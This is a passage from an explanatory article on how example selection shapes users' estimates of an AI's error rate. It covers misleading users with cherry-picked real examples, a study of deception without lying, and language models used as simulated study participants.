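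The obvious remedy is to state the real error rate and explain the choice of examples: "It is wrong about 1 time in 20. We picked these examples to show you where it fails." The explanation matters because, as the middle rows show, a user who knows the real rate but treats the examples as new evidence will still move away from that rate.

An overall rate also doesn't show where the errors are. If 5% of photos show tunnels and the assistant is wrong on 60% of those, it is wrong on only about 2% of the others. Giving the two rates separately would help the user more. The designer could also pick photos at random within each region, so that the share of failures in the examples roughly matches the real share.

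No experiment seems to have tested whether stating an AI's error rate corrects the impression left by a lesson full of failures. The closest evidence is the study by Shafto and colleagues, which shows that people take into account an explanation of how someone picked the examples. However, its participants judged lines and didn't estimate how often something fails.

### Misleading people with real examples

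A company can use the same methods to make people rely on its product too much. Suppose an AI is wrong 30% of the time and its seller shows ten real successes. A user who starts with no idea of the error rate and assumes these are a fair sample will estimate it at about 8%. A seller with a model of how users learn can increase their reliance further. In the blur example, showing a lucky success at 0.9 and a failure at 1 would move Anna's cut-off to 0.95 and Ben's to 0.9.

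*A cognitive analysis of deception without lying* (Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, 2017) describes both helpful and misleading communication with one equation, which is essentially the teacher's equation above. The sender favours messages that lead the receiver towards the truth when α is positive and away from it when α is negative.

They also studied when people choose to mislead. In one game, participants played a pirate who had to give an explorer a true hint about buried treasure. The hint could be helpful, misleading or uninformative. The 76 online participants chose the misleading hint much more often when the explorer expected a hint from a teammate than from an opponent. There was no such effect in an earlier version of the game, which only implied how suspicious the explorer was. The explorer was imaginary, so neither experiment shows how often such hints would fool anyone.

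Users may be especially open to this kind of deception when they believe the examples were chosen to teach them. Carefully chosen real mistakes can also reduce people's trust in an AI, as they did with the parents in Dreyfuss and Raux's chatbot study. Checking that every example is real doesn't protect users, because a selection of real examples can still mislead them. A seller could publish the rule for picking examples, or let an independent tester pick them. Adding a random sample with its error rate would let users see how unusual the chosen cases are.

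### Simulated participants

Instead of writing a learner model by hand, a designer could also try out lessons on a language model that stands in for the user. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) used 14 models that handle text and images, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in place of participants in adapted versions of five earlier studies of AI explanations. For most of the studies, they checked whether the models ranked the kinds of explanation in the same order as the human results did. For the loan study, they checked whether the models, like people, were less willing to make bigger changes. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse.

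| Task in the original study | Average correlation | Models with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict blood alcohol levels | 0.71 | 13 of 14 |
| Deciding with an AI's advice | 0.67 | 14 of 14 |
| Responding to film recommendations | 0.76 | 14 of 14 |
| Improving an AI by changing its training data | 0.57 | 12 of 14 |
| Acting on advice after a loan rejection | 0.51 | 14 of 14 |

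The teaching and reliance results are the most relevant here, but they are weaker than they look. Each of these studies compared only three conditions, which can be ordered in six ways. A random order would correlate positively with people's order half of the time and match it exactly one time in six. The 14 models are also not 14 independent tests, since they probably learned from much of the same text. In the teaching study, people had scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% under the three conditions, so even the order the models had to match may be uncertain. The models also did a different task from people, because they had probably seen the formula for blood alcohol in training and the researchers replaced it with invented data.

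The models can rank lessons correctly even if their scores are wrong. Kenny and colleagues point out that two bad thermometers will still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors differ by less than the temperatures do. Suppose people would score 64% after one lesson and 60% after another. If a model scores ten points higher than people after the first lesson and 12 points higher after the second, it still ranks the lessons correctly. If it scores 15 points higher after the second, it ranks them in the wrong order. Simulated participants should therefore be better at comparing very different lessons, such as written rules and photos, than at choosing between two similar sets of photos.

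The models can also do so well without help that explanations have little room to make a difference, as happened in a second reliance study, which involved sorting texts. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulations to narrow down the options but don't expect them to replace tests with people.

A hand-written learner model is cruder, but the designer can see what it assumes and calculate the best examples for it. A language model can respond to real photos without a list of rules, but the designer can't easily tell why one lesson works better on it than another. Kenny and colleagues also note that running one model many times shows how much its own answers vary, which may not match how much people differ. If every run behaves like Anna, the designer won't find out how badly the lesson works for Ben.
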